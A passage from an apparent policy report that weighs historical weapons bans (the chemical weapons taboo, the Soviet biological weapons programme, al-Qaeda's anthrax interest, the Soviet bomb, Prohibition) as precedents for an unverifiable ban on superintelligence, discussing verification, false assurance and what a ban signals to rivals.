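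The accidents Legro cites also don't rule out fear as an explanation. A general who was terrified of a gas war would be as eager to hush up an incident as one who thought gas was a nuisance. Legro says Halder seems to have worried that publicity would start a gas war. Britain's refusal to accept the evidence from China in 1944 supports Legro's view better, because the danger to India had passed by then.

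These incidents suggest that a ban can survive accidents and false alarms. In 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. The chiefs of staff were alarmed, partly because Britain could not verify a Soviet report of a gas attack. Both sides repeatedly gave each other the benefit of the doubt, even though surprise would have favoured whoever used gas first. They could do this because neither much wanted the weapon, so governments that badly wanted superintelligence might be less forgiving.

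#### A taboo

A taboo is a norm so settled that people reject the forbidden act without weighing its advantages. Richard Price developed the taboo explanation in an article, *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995), and in a book, *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He and Nina Tannenwald accept that armies were poorly prepared for gas warfare in 1939, but they think the moral and legal opposition to gas helps explain why. They argue that without this opposition, gas might well have become an ordinary weapon.

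By one account, the 1925 ban owed a lot to luck. In 1899, a conference at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had made one. Delegates agreed largely because they did not think it mattered. The 1899 ban failed completely in the First World War, but later diplomats could say they were only restating an old rule, which made the 1925 ban easier to accept.

In the 1920s, American and British chemical companies wanted tariffs, and the military departments in charge of gas wanted to avoid being closed, so both exaggerated what new gases could do. Their claims frightened the public so much that people demanded a ban, which neither group had intended. In Washington in 1922, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed one through against the unanimous advice of a committee of experts. That treaty never took effect, but its wording became the basis of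 the Geneva Protocol.

Price and Tannenwald's best evidence that the taboo grew stronger is the change in how people defended the use of gas. When the US Senate debated the Protocol, Senator David Reed could still argue that gas was more humane than bayonets and shrapnel. The United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975. In the 1980s Iraq first denied using gas, then admitted it but said that it supported the general ban and had to defend its territory.

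The excuses for using gas also show who the taboo failed to protect. Italy argued that Ethiopia was not a civilised nation. In 1988 the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that they saw the matter differently because they lived on "a civilized continent". Price and Tannenwald argue that linking gas to uncivilised behaviour made European governments less willing to gas each other but made it easier to excuse gassing people elsewhere.

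Moral condemnation alone was not enough to restrain governments. Between the wars, public opinion also condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, and governments did both within a year or so of going to war. Gas was still not fully taboo in 1944, since Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to consider using it on Germany. They refused because they preferred bombs they knew would work, as Legro would expect. A year later, some American commanders, including the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, were considering gas against Japan. Military dislike of gas therefore explains American restraint there less well than Roosevelt's public promise in 1943 not to use gas first, or the feeling that gas was illegitimate.

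Fear of retaliation seems the best guide to which countries suffered gas attacks, but it does not explain why governments feared gas more than bombs. Explaining that requires either Legro's or Price's account, and the causes they describe probably reinforced each other. An army that disliked gas had little reason to challenge the ban, and the ban gave it a respectable reason to spend its money on something else.

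### Inspectors, and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, finally banned the development, production and stockpiling of chemical weapons. Members also promise "never under any circumstances" to use them, so they may not retaliate with gas. Because some chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, the convention defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. A factory may make a toxic chemical for a permitted use, in amounts that suit that use, but not for a weapon.

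Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their stocks and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to the sites. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. This is far more than the Protocol achieved, though a handful of countries, including Egypt and North Korea, have never joined the Convention.

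Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention only after it had been caught using chemical weapons. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Price (2013) points out in *The World's Red Line* that the attack pushed other governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships had removed by the following summer.

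In *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013), Price argued that the attack was strengthening the taboo, because both sides in the war denied responsibility and so many people were outraged. But the Syrian government went on using gas for years, and the taboo did more to make it deny the attacks than to prevent them. International investigators blamed the government for several attacks with chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that inspectors could not have removed from the country. They also blamed it for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

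Inspectors had doubted for years that Syria's declaration was complete, but they could not force entry to sites it hid. When investigators identified the culprit, Russia used its Security Council veto to end their mandate. The United States and its allies bombed Syrian targets twice, and in 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights. After the government fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors visit sites that the old one had never declared.

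Inspections removed most of Syria's chemical weapons but did not stop the attacks. A verified AI treaty could fail in the same way if a violator had a powerful ally, or if it could use ordinary data centres for banned work as Syria used ordinary chlorine for attacks.

### From banning use to banning development

Supporters of an unverifiable AI ban can take some encouragement from the Protocol, a short promise without inspectors that helped make chemical weapons disreputable and eventually led to a much stronger treaty. But that treaty came 68 years later, and the taboo seems to have needed the time to develop. BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement* summarises Price's view that the longer armies went without using chemical weapons, the surer people became that nobody should use them.

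Gas attacks are also hard to hide, because they leave burned survivors and contaminated soil and usually draw journalists. Governments knew about the victims in Ethiopia and Iran even when they ignored them. A secret AI project might leave no comparable evidence until it had succeeded, so its builders could face stigma only if an insider talked or an intelligence agency found them.

A general who suspected that the enemy had secret stocks of gas had a reason not to use his own, but under a ban on developing superintelligence, a government that suspects a rival of cheating would probably have a reason to cheat too.

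The biggest difference is that the Protocol banned only the use of chemical weapons. Germany could make tabun and store it throughout the war without harming the enemy, because using it was a separate decision. People who fear losing control of superintelligence think the danger begins when somebody builds it. If they are right, a ban on misuse would come too late, and a ban on development would need the controls on research and production that the diplomats of the 1920s thought impossible.

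## Soviet biological weapons and the problem of false assurance

In 1972 governments agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development of a whole class of weapons. Diplomats in the 1920s had thought such a ban impossible, and governments reached agreement by leaving out any means of verification. The convention is the closest weapons precedent for an unverifiable ban on superintelligence, and the Soviet Union was violating it from the day it took effect.

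### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, before the convention existed. Britain, which also no longer had an offensive programme, proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then settled the final wording with the Americans. Leitenberg reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that their version dropped two key parts of the British draft, a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification.

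The convention took effect in March 1975. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons, but they may keep germs and toxins in types and amounts that suit peaceful or protective work. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make bombs. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention has 189 members but still no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

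### How the Soviet programme grew

The Soviet Union began working on biological weapons in about 1928. By the late 1960s the programme was achieving so little that military commanders considered closing it, according to Igor Domaradskij, one of its scientists. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) credits the programme's revival mainly to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who had impressed Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money for genetic engineering and apparently realised that weapons were the way to get it. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, wanted to save it from the sceptics.

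Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the convention. The programme was already secret, so the ban did not cause the secrecy. Its sponsors had reasons for enlarging it that had little to do with the treaty, though they also claimed that the Americans were still making such weapons.

Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other drugs. Zilinskas says a top-secret edict ordered its creation in 1971, while *Biopreparat*, a CounterVortex blog post, dates its founding to 1973. One of its projects, code-named Ferment, used genetic engineering to develop germs for use against people. A separate programme, Ekology, covered weapons against animals and crops.

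Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, plus a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories were on standby, and together they could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war with the United States.

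The weapons were less advanced than the plans. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents, but its stockpiles still consisted of strains that had not been genetically modified. Its bombers could not have delivered these weapons to the continental United States, except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence for reports of a germ warhead on an intercontinental missile. The likely targets were Europe and China.

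Estimates of the program's workforce vary. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a 2012 book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, is the fullest history, and a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly gives its total as 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. CounterVortex cites accounts of about 30,000 people in Biopreparat and 10,000 under the defence ministry. The lower count seems to leave out the agriculture and health ministries, which may explain part of the difference.

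Even 40,000 is a lot of people to keep a secret, yet for more than a decade the Soviet programme produced no informants who could describe it to the West from the inside. Supporters of an AI ban hope that a large covert project would produce such informants. The Soviet authorities divided the work so that few people understood the whole, and even Biopreparat's managers did not learn how leaders made the main decisions. Zilinskas says the programme had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal, so in this case the ban made the work harder to detect.

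### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military factory in Sverdlovsk, and the wind carried them over nearby districts and six villages. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* attributes the leak to a filter failure and puts the death toll at 60 to 100. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat.

The first public report in the West came that October, when a newspaper run by Soviet émigrés in West Germany described an explosion that might have killed a thousand people. In March 1980 the US State Department announced "disturbing indications" that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* treated the announcement as an example of the Carter administration overreacting and sending conflicting signals. The Soviet news agency Tass replied with "A Germ of Lying",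 an article accusing Washington of trying to speed up the arms race, according to the National Security Archive.

American officials disagreed about how much the outbreak proved. In a secret assessment from about that time, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, an interagency committee found a "high probability" that the Sverdlovsk site still had an active biological weapons programme. The State Department dissented, accepting that the accident involved biological weapons stocks but seeing too little evidence that the site was currently producing such weapons.

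The argument continued for years because no outsiders could examine the site. The Soviet government refused to discuss the outbreak in detail, calling it a domestic public health matter. It later became more willing to discuss it, and in April 1988 the US National Academy of Sciences held a public meeting on the incident. Einsel (1988) reported on the meeting to the CIA's deputy director in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*. Some respected American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet story plausible.

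Meselson later helped to disprove the contaminated meat explanation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and other scientists went to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site, and livestock had died further along the same line. Contaminated meat would not have produced that pattern. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) explains that the strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before people fell ill.

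### Pasechnik's defection and Yeltsin's admission

The Soviet programme lost its secrecy because of one man. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major research institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and told British and American officials what he knew. (Zilinskas dates the defection to March, Leitenberg to late October.)

Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as 15 times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Politburo documents prove that he knew about it, although Leitenberg says that the military habitually lied to him too. In 1986, the Politburo had discussed destroying the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme, which would have removed the most incriminating evidence but preserved the ability to make more weapons.

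Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, publicly admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to end the programme. But he left the same military officials in charge, and after more defections Britain and the United States concluded that the work was still going on that September. They got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, in which it promised access to its military biological sites. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996.

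Western aid opened the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, which switched to civilian work. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, when Leitenberg wrote that nobody could tell whether offensive work continued there. Under Vladimir Putin, senior Russian officials have gone back to saying the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

### Did the convention make the West complacent?

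The Soviet programme shows that a country can break an unverified ban on a huge scale. False assurance is a further claim about the ban's effect on other countries. In its full version, the claim is that a ban makes governments more confident that their rivals have stopped, that this confidence makes them less vigilant or less well defended, and that the danger then grows unnoticed.

Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme more than two years before any country signed the convention, so the convention did not trick the United States into disarming. His government thought biological weapons had little military value, and it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. If the convention did harm, it must have done so by weakening intelligence work or defences against disease.

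According to Time's *New report on germ research*, Western intelligence agencies had suspected the Sverdlovsk site of developing biological weapons. But they did not know that the programme had dozens of sites, and they badly underestimated its size until Pasechnik defected.

The evidence that defences suffered is stronger. The United States spent little on biological defence in the 1970s. In 1979, the year of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, Britain handed its military microbiology laboratory at Porton Down to the civilian health service. Trust in the convention may have contributed to both decisions, but so could tight budgets and the view, older than the convention, that germs made poor weapons. American spending grew several times over in the 1980s, so if the convention did make Washington complacent, the effect lasted less than a decade.

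The argument is weakest where it claims that complacency kept the danger hidden. From 1980 the United States openly accused the Soviet Union and spent more on defence, yet most of the programme stayed hidden for another nine years. Extreme secrecy in a closed country seems to explain this better than inattention in Washington. More vigilance in the 1970s might have produced vaccines and detectors sooner, but it might not have uncovered Biopreparat.

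In "Lulling and Stimulating Effects of Arms Control", published in 1987, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones asked more broadly whether treaties make governments complacent (lulling) or prompt them to work harder on their defences (stimulating). The 1963 test ban, which prohibited nuclear explosions everywhere except underground, is an example of stimulation. To win over his military chiefs, President Kennedy promised to continue testing underground, maintain the weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere, and get better at detecting foreign tests. The United States then carried out far more tests underground than it ever had above ground.

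Some critics still believe that arms control treaties usually lull countries into complacency. In *Overselling and Underperforming*, Trachtenberg (2021) argues that the United States cut its nuclear arsenal under various treaties and often failed to modernise what was left, while the Soviet Union and then Russia kept building better weapons and evading the rules. But several of those treaties had extensive verification, so if they made Americans complacent, verification does not prevent complacency. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 also gave American leaders another reason to neglect nuclear weapons.

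A ban that makes countries complacent is not necessarily harmful. Suppose that without a ban there is a 50% chance that a rival builds a dangerous weapon, and a 40% chance that other countries are unprepared if it does. The chance of both is 20%. If a ban cuts the chance of the weapon being built to 20%, but complacency doubles the chance of being unprepared to 80%, the combined chance falls to 16%. If the ban cuts the chance of the weapon being built only to 40%, with the same complacency, the combined chance rises to 32%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why false assurance is most worrying when a ban deters few cheats.

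### What the convention achieved anyway

Most countries seem to have complied with the ban, though nobody can be sure without inspections. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by the specialist Richard Guthrie, argues that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many feared and that the convention deserves much of the credit. It may well deserve some, but many governments had little use for such weapons, and it did not deter a few that wanted them. South Africa joined in 1975 and ran a secret programme in the 1980s. Iraq signed in 1972 but did not ratify until 1991, and by the Gulf War it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin.

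The convention also gave other governments a legal basis for their accusations. Without it, Biopreparat's work would have been as lawful as Germany's production of tabun in the 1940s, and Britain and the United States could have complained about it but not called it a violation. Because of the ban, Gorbachev had a reason to lie about the work and the two governments had a reason to keep pressing him.

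A government can make an accusation it knows is false. From 1949 until the 1980s, the Soviet Union falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons. In 2022 Russia complained to the Security Council about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it to set up an investigation. Under a ban without inspectors, an innocent country has trouble disproving an accusation, and a guilty one can exploit the confusion.

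### Talks on verification in 2025 and 2026

Governments began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the convention in the 1990s, but the effort collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 they created a working group to return to the subject. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists seven topics on the group's agenda, including compliance and verification.

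When the group met in Geneva in August 2026, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any verification system to treat all members equally. Every decision requires consensus. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in earlier sessions, though most delegations supported its general direction.

Delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text by the end of August, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The agreed text included most of the passages on what future verification talks might cover. But Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding". The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a full review of the convention in 2027.

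Even if the session succeeds, the draft would set up another working group to discuss verification, not an inspectorate. After more than half a century, members are still deciding whether to negotiate what Britain's original draft contained, which is a bad sign for plans to pass an AI ban first and add verification later. Governments took even longer to agree on inspections for chemical weapons.

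The UN secretary-general is separately responsible for investigating the use of biological weapons. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries called for a review of the rules for these investigations, which have not changed since 1990. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a Russian state media report, gives their position. Even if the rules are revised, the procedure starts from an alleged attack, so it would not expose a programme like Biopreparat that never used its weapons in war.

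### How an AI ban could create false assurance

After a superintelligence ban passed, legislators might move on to other problems and cut the budget for monitoring foreign laboratories. Philanthropists and governments might stop funding research on controlling powerful AI, thinking that nobody would need it. The risk of false assurance seems greatest with a purely national ban. American officials could truthfully report that every data centre in the country was obeying the law, and voters could easily take this to mean that nobody anywhere was building superintelligence.

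People might also read too much into a failure to find violations. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a secret project, and its intelligence agencies would have a 10% chance of discovering such a project in a given year. If they find nothing for a year, the government should lower its estimate only to about 18%. If the agencies would have had a 90% chance of discovering the project, the estimate should fall to about 2%. In both cases, investigators would report that they had found no violations.

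Even a perfect record of compliance with a fixed limit on computing power would provide less assurance each year as algorithms improved. Companies doing permitted AI work could also provide cover for forbidden projects, as vaccine work did for Biopreparat, because both use many of the same people and machines.

Legislators could guard against much of this when they write the ban. Kennedy's promise to improve the detection of foreign tests is a useful model. A superintelligence law could give the search for covert projects its own protected budget and require officials to publish a yearly estimate of how large a project they would probably miss. The estimate would be rough, but politicians would find it harder to claim that the danger had gone.

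A treaty could include the right to visit a site quickly after a suspicious incident. If foreign doctors had been able to examine patients and records in Sverdlovsk in 1979, they could probably have answered within weeks a question that took 15 years to settle. Governments could also make it easier for insiders to come forward by offering them asylum and a safe way to make contact. Pasechnik revealed more about the Soviet program than a decade of suspicion had, but a ban should not rely on someone like him coming forward in time.

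Kennedy also kept the United States ready to resume atmospheric testing, as he had promised, but this would be a poor model for a superintelligence ban. A government could keep a team and a large stock of chips ready to build superintelligence if a rival cheated, which would protect it against being too trusting. But a rival that saw such preparations would have good reason to make its own. The Soviet standby factories were dangerous because they were ready in the same way and could begin mass production within a year.

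## Records of whether bans drew states towards a weapon

Some critics argue that banning a technology leads others to think it is worth having. In several cases a country or group seems to have reasoned this way, but most were responding to something other than a ban.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls part of this worry an attention hazard. Drawing attention to an especially potent idea can raise the risk from it, even if the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has too many options to examine them all, so a warning about one of them shortens the search. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the idea is valuable. The paper lists such hazards but does not estimate how common or serious they are.

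A ban could therefore draw a rival's attention to a technology it had overlooked, or raise its opinion of one it already knew about. China and the United States already know about AI, so only the second effect is relevant to them.

### How far a ban should change a rival's mind

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that superintelligence would be decisive, meaning that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. Then another country bans it. If the government thinks such a ban would be 1.5 times as likely if superintelligence were decisive than if it were not, it should multiply its odds by 1.5. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, which become 4.5 to 7, or about 39%. A government that started at 80% would have odds of 4 to 1, which become 6 to 1, or about 86%.

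The table gives the new belief for three kinds of evidence. All the figures are illustrative.

| Belief beforehand | Evidence 1.5 times as likely if the technology is decisive | Evidence 10 times as likely | Evidence half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 81% | 18% |
| 80% | 86% | 98% | 67% |
| 95% | 97% | 99% | 90% |

Governments find it easiest to give up weapons they don't much want. The delegates who banned gas shells in 1899 thought the ban hardly mattered, and Nixon's advisers saw little military use for biological weapons. A rival that knew this history might take a ban on superintelligence as a sign that the technology was disappointing.

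### Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

Shiro Ishii was the Japanese army doctor who ran Unit 731, which tested germ weapons on prisoners. His is the only case here in which a treaty is said to have made someone want the weapon, and the evidence is poor. Ouvry's *When Entomology Became Evil*, a page from a company that makes protective equipment, summarises a 2023 magazine article by J. R. Schrock. According to the summary, the 1925 Protocol reinforced Ishii's belief that biological weapons must have special properties, since otherwise nobody would have banned them. Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program* gives a similar account, in which Ishii thought that a weapon the whole world was willing to outlaw could help Japan expand. Neither account quotes anything Ishii wrote or said at the time.

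Ishii may well have made the argument, and it would have been a good way to get funding from generals. But he also told them that bacteria were cheaper to produce than other weapons, and no record shows which point persuaded them. The army did not set up his laboratory in Tokyo until 1932, seven years after the Protocol and a year after Japan invaded Manchuria, where Unit 731 later found its victims. The word "reinforced" also suggests that Ishii was already interested.

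If he did draw this conclusion from the Protocol, he read too much into it. Diplomats had added germ warfare to its ban on gas at Poland's suggestion, with little evidence that germs would work as weapons.

### Al-Zawahiri's memo

The evidence about al-Qaeda is much better, because it includes a written statement by the man who made the decision. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atef, about a book he had been reading on chemical and biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces part of the message, in which al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them from easily available materials.

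The message came from one of two computers that Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought in Kabul. ArtsJournal (2004) repeats his account that he paid $1,100 for them after a thief took them from al-Qaeda's office the night before the city fell. The desktop held nearly a thousand documents, and al-Zawahiri had been its main user. Stolen computers are not ideal evidence, but the message fits what else is known about the programme. American troops later found letters near Kandahar to al-Zawahiri from a Pakistani microbiologist who was trying to buy anthrax for him.

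Al-Zawahiri was describing public warnings, not a ban. One of those warnings may have come from William Cohen, the American defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Searchers in Afghanistan allegedly found a photograph of him doing it. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 24 years when al-Zawahiri wrote the memo, and if his account is right, it had not drawn al-Qaeda's attention.

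Warnings like Cohen's also revealed more than a ban would, because they suggested that the weapons were easy to make as well as deadly. Ease matters a great deal to a group that budgeted between $2,000 and $4,000 to start the project.

Even so, the warnings probably only steered an ambition al-Qaeda already had. According to Harmouch (2026), its leaders regarded acquiring weapons of mass destruction as an obligation, and bin Laden had called it a religious duty in 1998. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, traced the group's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda seems never to have obtained a dangerous strain of anthrax, and it abandoned its laboratory after the American invasion in 2001.

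This is a warning for people who campaign against superintelligence, since they have to tell the public how powerful it might be. But they say this whether or not a ban passes, and so do critics who want the opposite policy. A small group that heard them would still need thousands of chips to build it.

### Flerov and the missing physics papers

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, noticed that articles on uranium had vanished from foreign journals. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he concluded that other countries had made the subject secret because they were working on an atomic bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, the government's science chief Sergei Kaftanov, and Stalin.

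Flerov reasoned well. No law had banned uranium research, but scientists and governments had stopped publishing it, and physicists in several countries rarely do that at the same time unless they have something to hide. This silence belongs in the table's middle column and is much stronger evidence than a ban would be.

It is harder to tell what difference his letters made. Kurchatov and Kaftanov confirmed they had received theirs, and some Russian accounts treat the one to Kaftanov as decisive, while others give more credit to spies. The Wilson Center Digital Archive says Stalin's own scientists and intelligence reports both pushed him to start a small programme. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* mentions only the intelligence.

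In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says spies sent Moscow a British report in October 1941 explaining that a bomb was feasible. The secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, suspected a trap, and nothing happened. Information about German research then reached Stalin by another route, and on 28 September 1942 he ordered a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible.

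Soviet interest in uranium began before the papers disappeared. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, date the disappearance to the end of 1940, but the Soviet Academy of Sciences had already set up a uranium commission that July. Open publication also attracted Soviet attention, as secrecy had attracted Flerov's. In February 1941 the Kharkov physicist Viktor Maslov urged military work on uranium because of what foreigners had published. Two physicists in Leningrad, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used a 1940 paper by Rudolf Peierls to help estimate how much uranium a bomb would need. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it.

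The hint and the spying led to a project that, by Holloway's estimate, still had no more than about a thousand people in early 1945. After Hiroshima, Stalin made it the country's highest priority, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, most of them miners, prospectors and builders. Seeing the bomb work attracted him far more than his rivals' secrecy had. An AI ban that prevented such a demonstration would remove the strongest attraction.

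A ban on superintelligence research would make it harder to infer a secret project from silence, as Flerov did. If American laboratories stopped publishing tomorrow, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect a secret project. But if Congress had outlawed the research, the laboratories would stop publishing even if they were obeying the law. Beijing would then have less reason for alarm, but would also be less likely to notice a real secret project.

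### Soviet disbelief in the American renunciation

When Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, some people in the Soviet programme thought he was lying. Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat and moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had only hidden the work better. The United States was in fact destroying its stockpile and laying off researchers.

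Alibek's account is good evidence of what Soviet scientists believed, or at least of what their superiors told them, but weaker evidence of why the leadership expanded the programme in 1971, four years before he joined it. Leaders who were about to break a treaty had an obvious reason to tell their staff that the other side was cheating. Russia has not opened the military archives that might show whether the leaders believed it themselves.

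American deception may have contributed. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, reported in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American intelligence had used a double agent to persuade Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing the biological weapons work it had publicly renounced. Nobody has shown that the reported deception changed any decision in Moscow, and the scientists and generals who wanted a bigger programme had many other reasons.

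Ishii supposedly wanted germ weapons because other countries had sincerely banned them, whereas Alibek's Soviet colleagues thought the American renunciation was a sham and inferred that the Americans must value the weapons. Inspections could have eased the Soviet suspicion but would not have changed Ishii's reasoning, so the Soviet case is an argument only against unverifiable bans.

### What Washington and Beijing already say about AI

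The White House (2025) called its national AI plan *Winning the Race* and described a contest for global dominance. If American leaders believe Trump's claim that whoever wins superintelligence wins, they are near the bottom of the table, and a foreign ban would barely change their minds.

Chinese leaders also treat AI as strategically important, but they say less about a single decisive breakthrough. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should become self-reliant in AI and concentrate on applications, and he warned that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. In August a government plan set targets for spreading AI through the economy, including 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Neither his remarks nor the plan referred to a race to superintelligence that only one country could win.

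In September 2026, after Trump met Xi, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. The American announcement called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The Chinese statement a day later called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The different names are slight evidence that Beijing is less committed than Washington to the idea of superintelligence, but they may also reflect ordinary diplomatic caution.

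If Beijing's interest is closer to 30% than to 80%, an American ban could raise it by several points. But Chinese officials can already read what American companies and politicians say about superintelligence, so they would learn little from a ban except how many legislators had become afraid of the technology.

A ban could reveal more about timing and methods. If Congress suddenly passed one after a secret briefing, rivals might conclude that an American laboratory was close to success. A law that named particular algorithms would be worse, because it would give a covert project a list of things to try. Limits on chips or total computation reveal much less. MIRI wants to restrict research as well, so whoever wrote its rules would have to be careful about how much detail they published.

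### A ban that signals danger

Supporters want to ban superintelligence mainly because its builders might lose control of it. A rival that shared this concern would have less reason to build superintelligence, even if it also became more certain that the technology was powerful.

The earlier payoffs, 100 for a controlled superintelligence and −1,000 for losing control, show how this could happen. Suppose a government thinks the chance of losing control is either 5% or 20%, and gives the higher figure a one-in-five chance of being right. Its overall estimate is 8%, so building is worth 92 − 80 = 12. Now suppose its rival is three times as likely to adopt a ban if the higher figure is right. After seeing a ban, the government should give that figure a 43% chance, which raises its overall estimate to 11.4% and lowers the value of building to about −26. Fairly modest evidence of danger would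 therefore reverse the decision. In the earlier example, evidence of value moved a government only from 80% to 86%.

A ban would be most persuasive if it came from the country in the lead. A country that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading everyone to stop, but the United States would be giving up its lead and a great deal of money. Chinese officials could see American companies cancelling projects and losing investors, even without inspection rights.

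Two historical cases give reason to doubt that this would be enough. Nixon also justified his decision partly by the risk of losing control of biological weapons, warning that they could cause global epidemics, but the Soviet Union expanded its programme anyway. Before Hiroshima, the physicist Niels Bohr wanted the Americans to approach Stalin about the bomb, hoping that both countries would see it as a common threat. Holloway once agreed with Bohr but came to think that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb regardless. He still thinks Truman should have told Stalin about the bomb and proposed talks on handling it after the war. Instead, the two governments had no substantive discussion of it between Hiroshima and the opening of UN negotiations in June 1946.

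The new dialogue at least gives American officials a place to explain why they fear superintelligence. It also lets Chinese officials ask awkward questions, surely including whether the ban covers the Pentagon. If the ban stopped only private companies, Beijing could reasonably conclude that the American government thought superintelligence too dangerous for others to own but wanted it for itself.

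## Prices and consumption under alcohol and drug prohibition

American Prohibition is the usual example of a ban that drove an activity underground. From January 1920 to December 1933 the Constitution forbade anyone to make, sell or transport alcoholic drinks, and bootleggers sold them anyway. A busy illegal trade does not show how much drinking the ban prevented, but economists have tried to estimate that, as well as how bans affect the price of cocaine and heroin. Their estimates help determine how much of a banned activity ends and how much only goes into hiding, which the displacement argument usually leaves open.

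### What sellers charge for breaking the law

Reuter and Kleiman's *Risks and Prices* (1986) gives the standard account of an illegal market. Dealers demand extra pay for the risk of prison, much as deep-sea divers do for dangerous work, and they pass the costs of enforcement on to their customers. If the police seize a third of all shipments, smugglers have to send 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram they sell, and they add the cost of the lost half-kilogram to the price.

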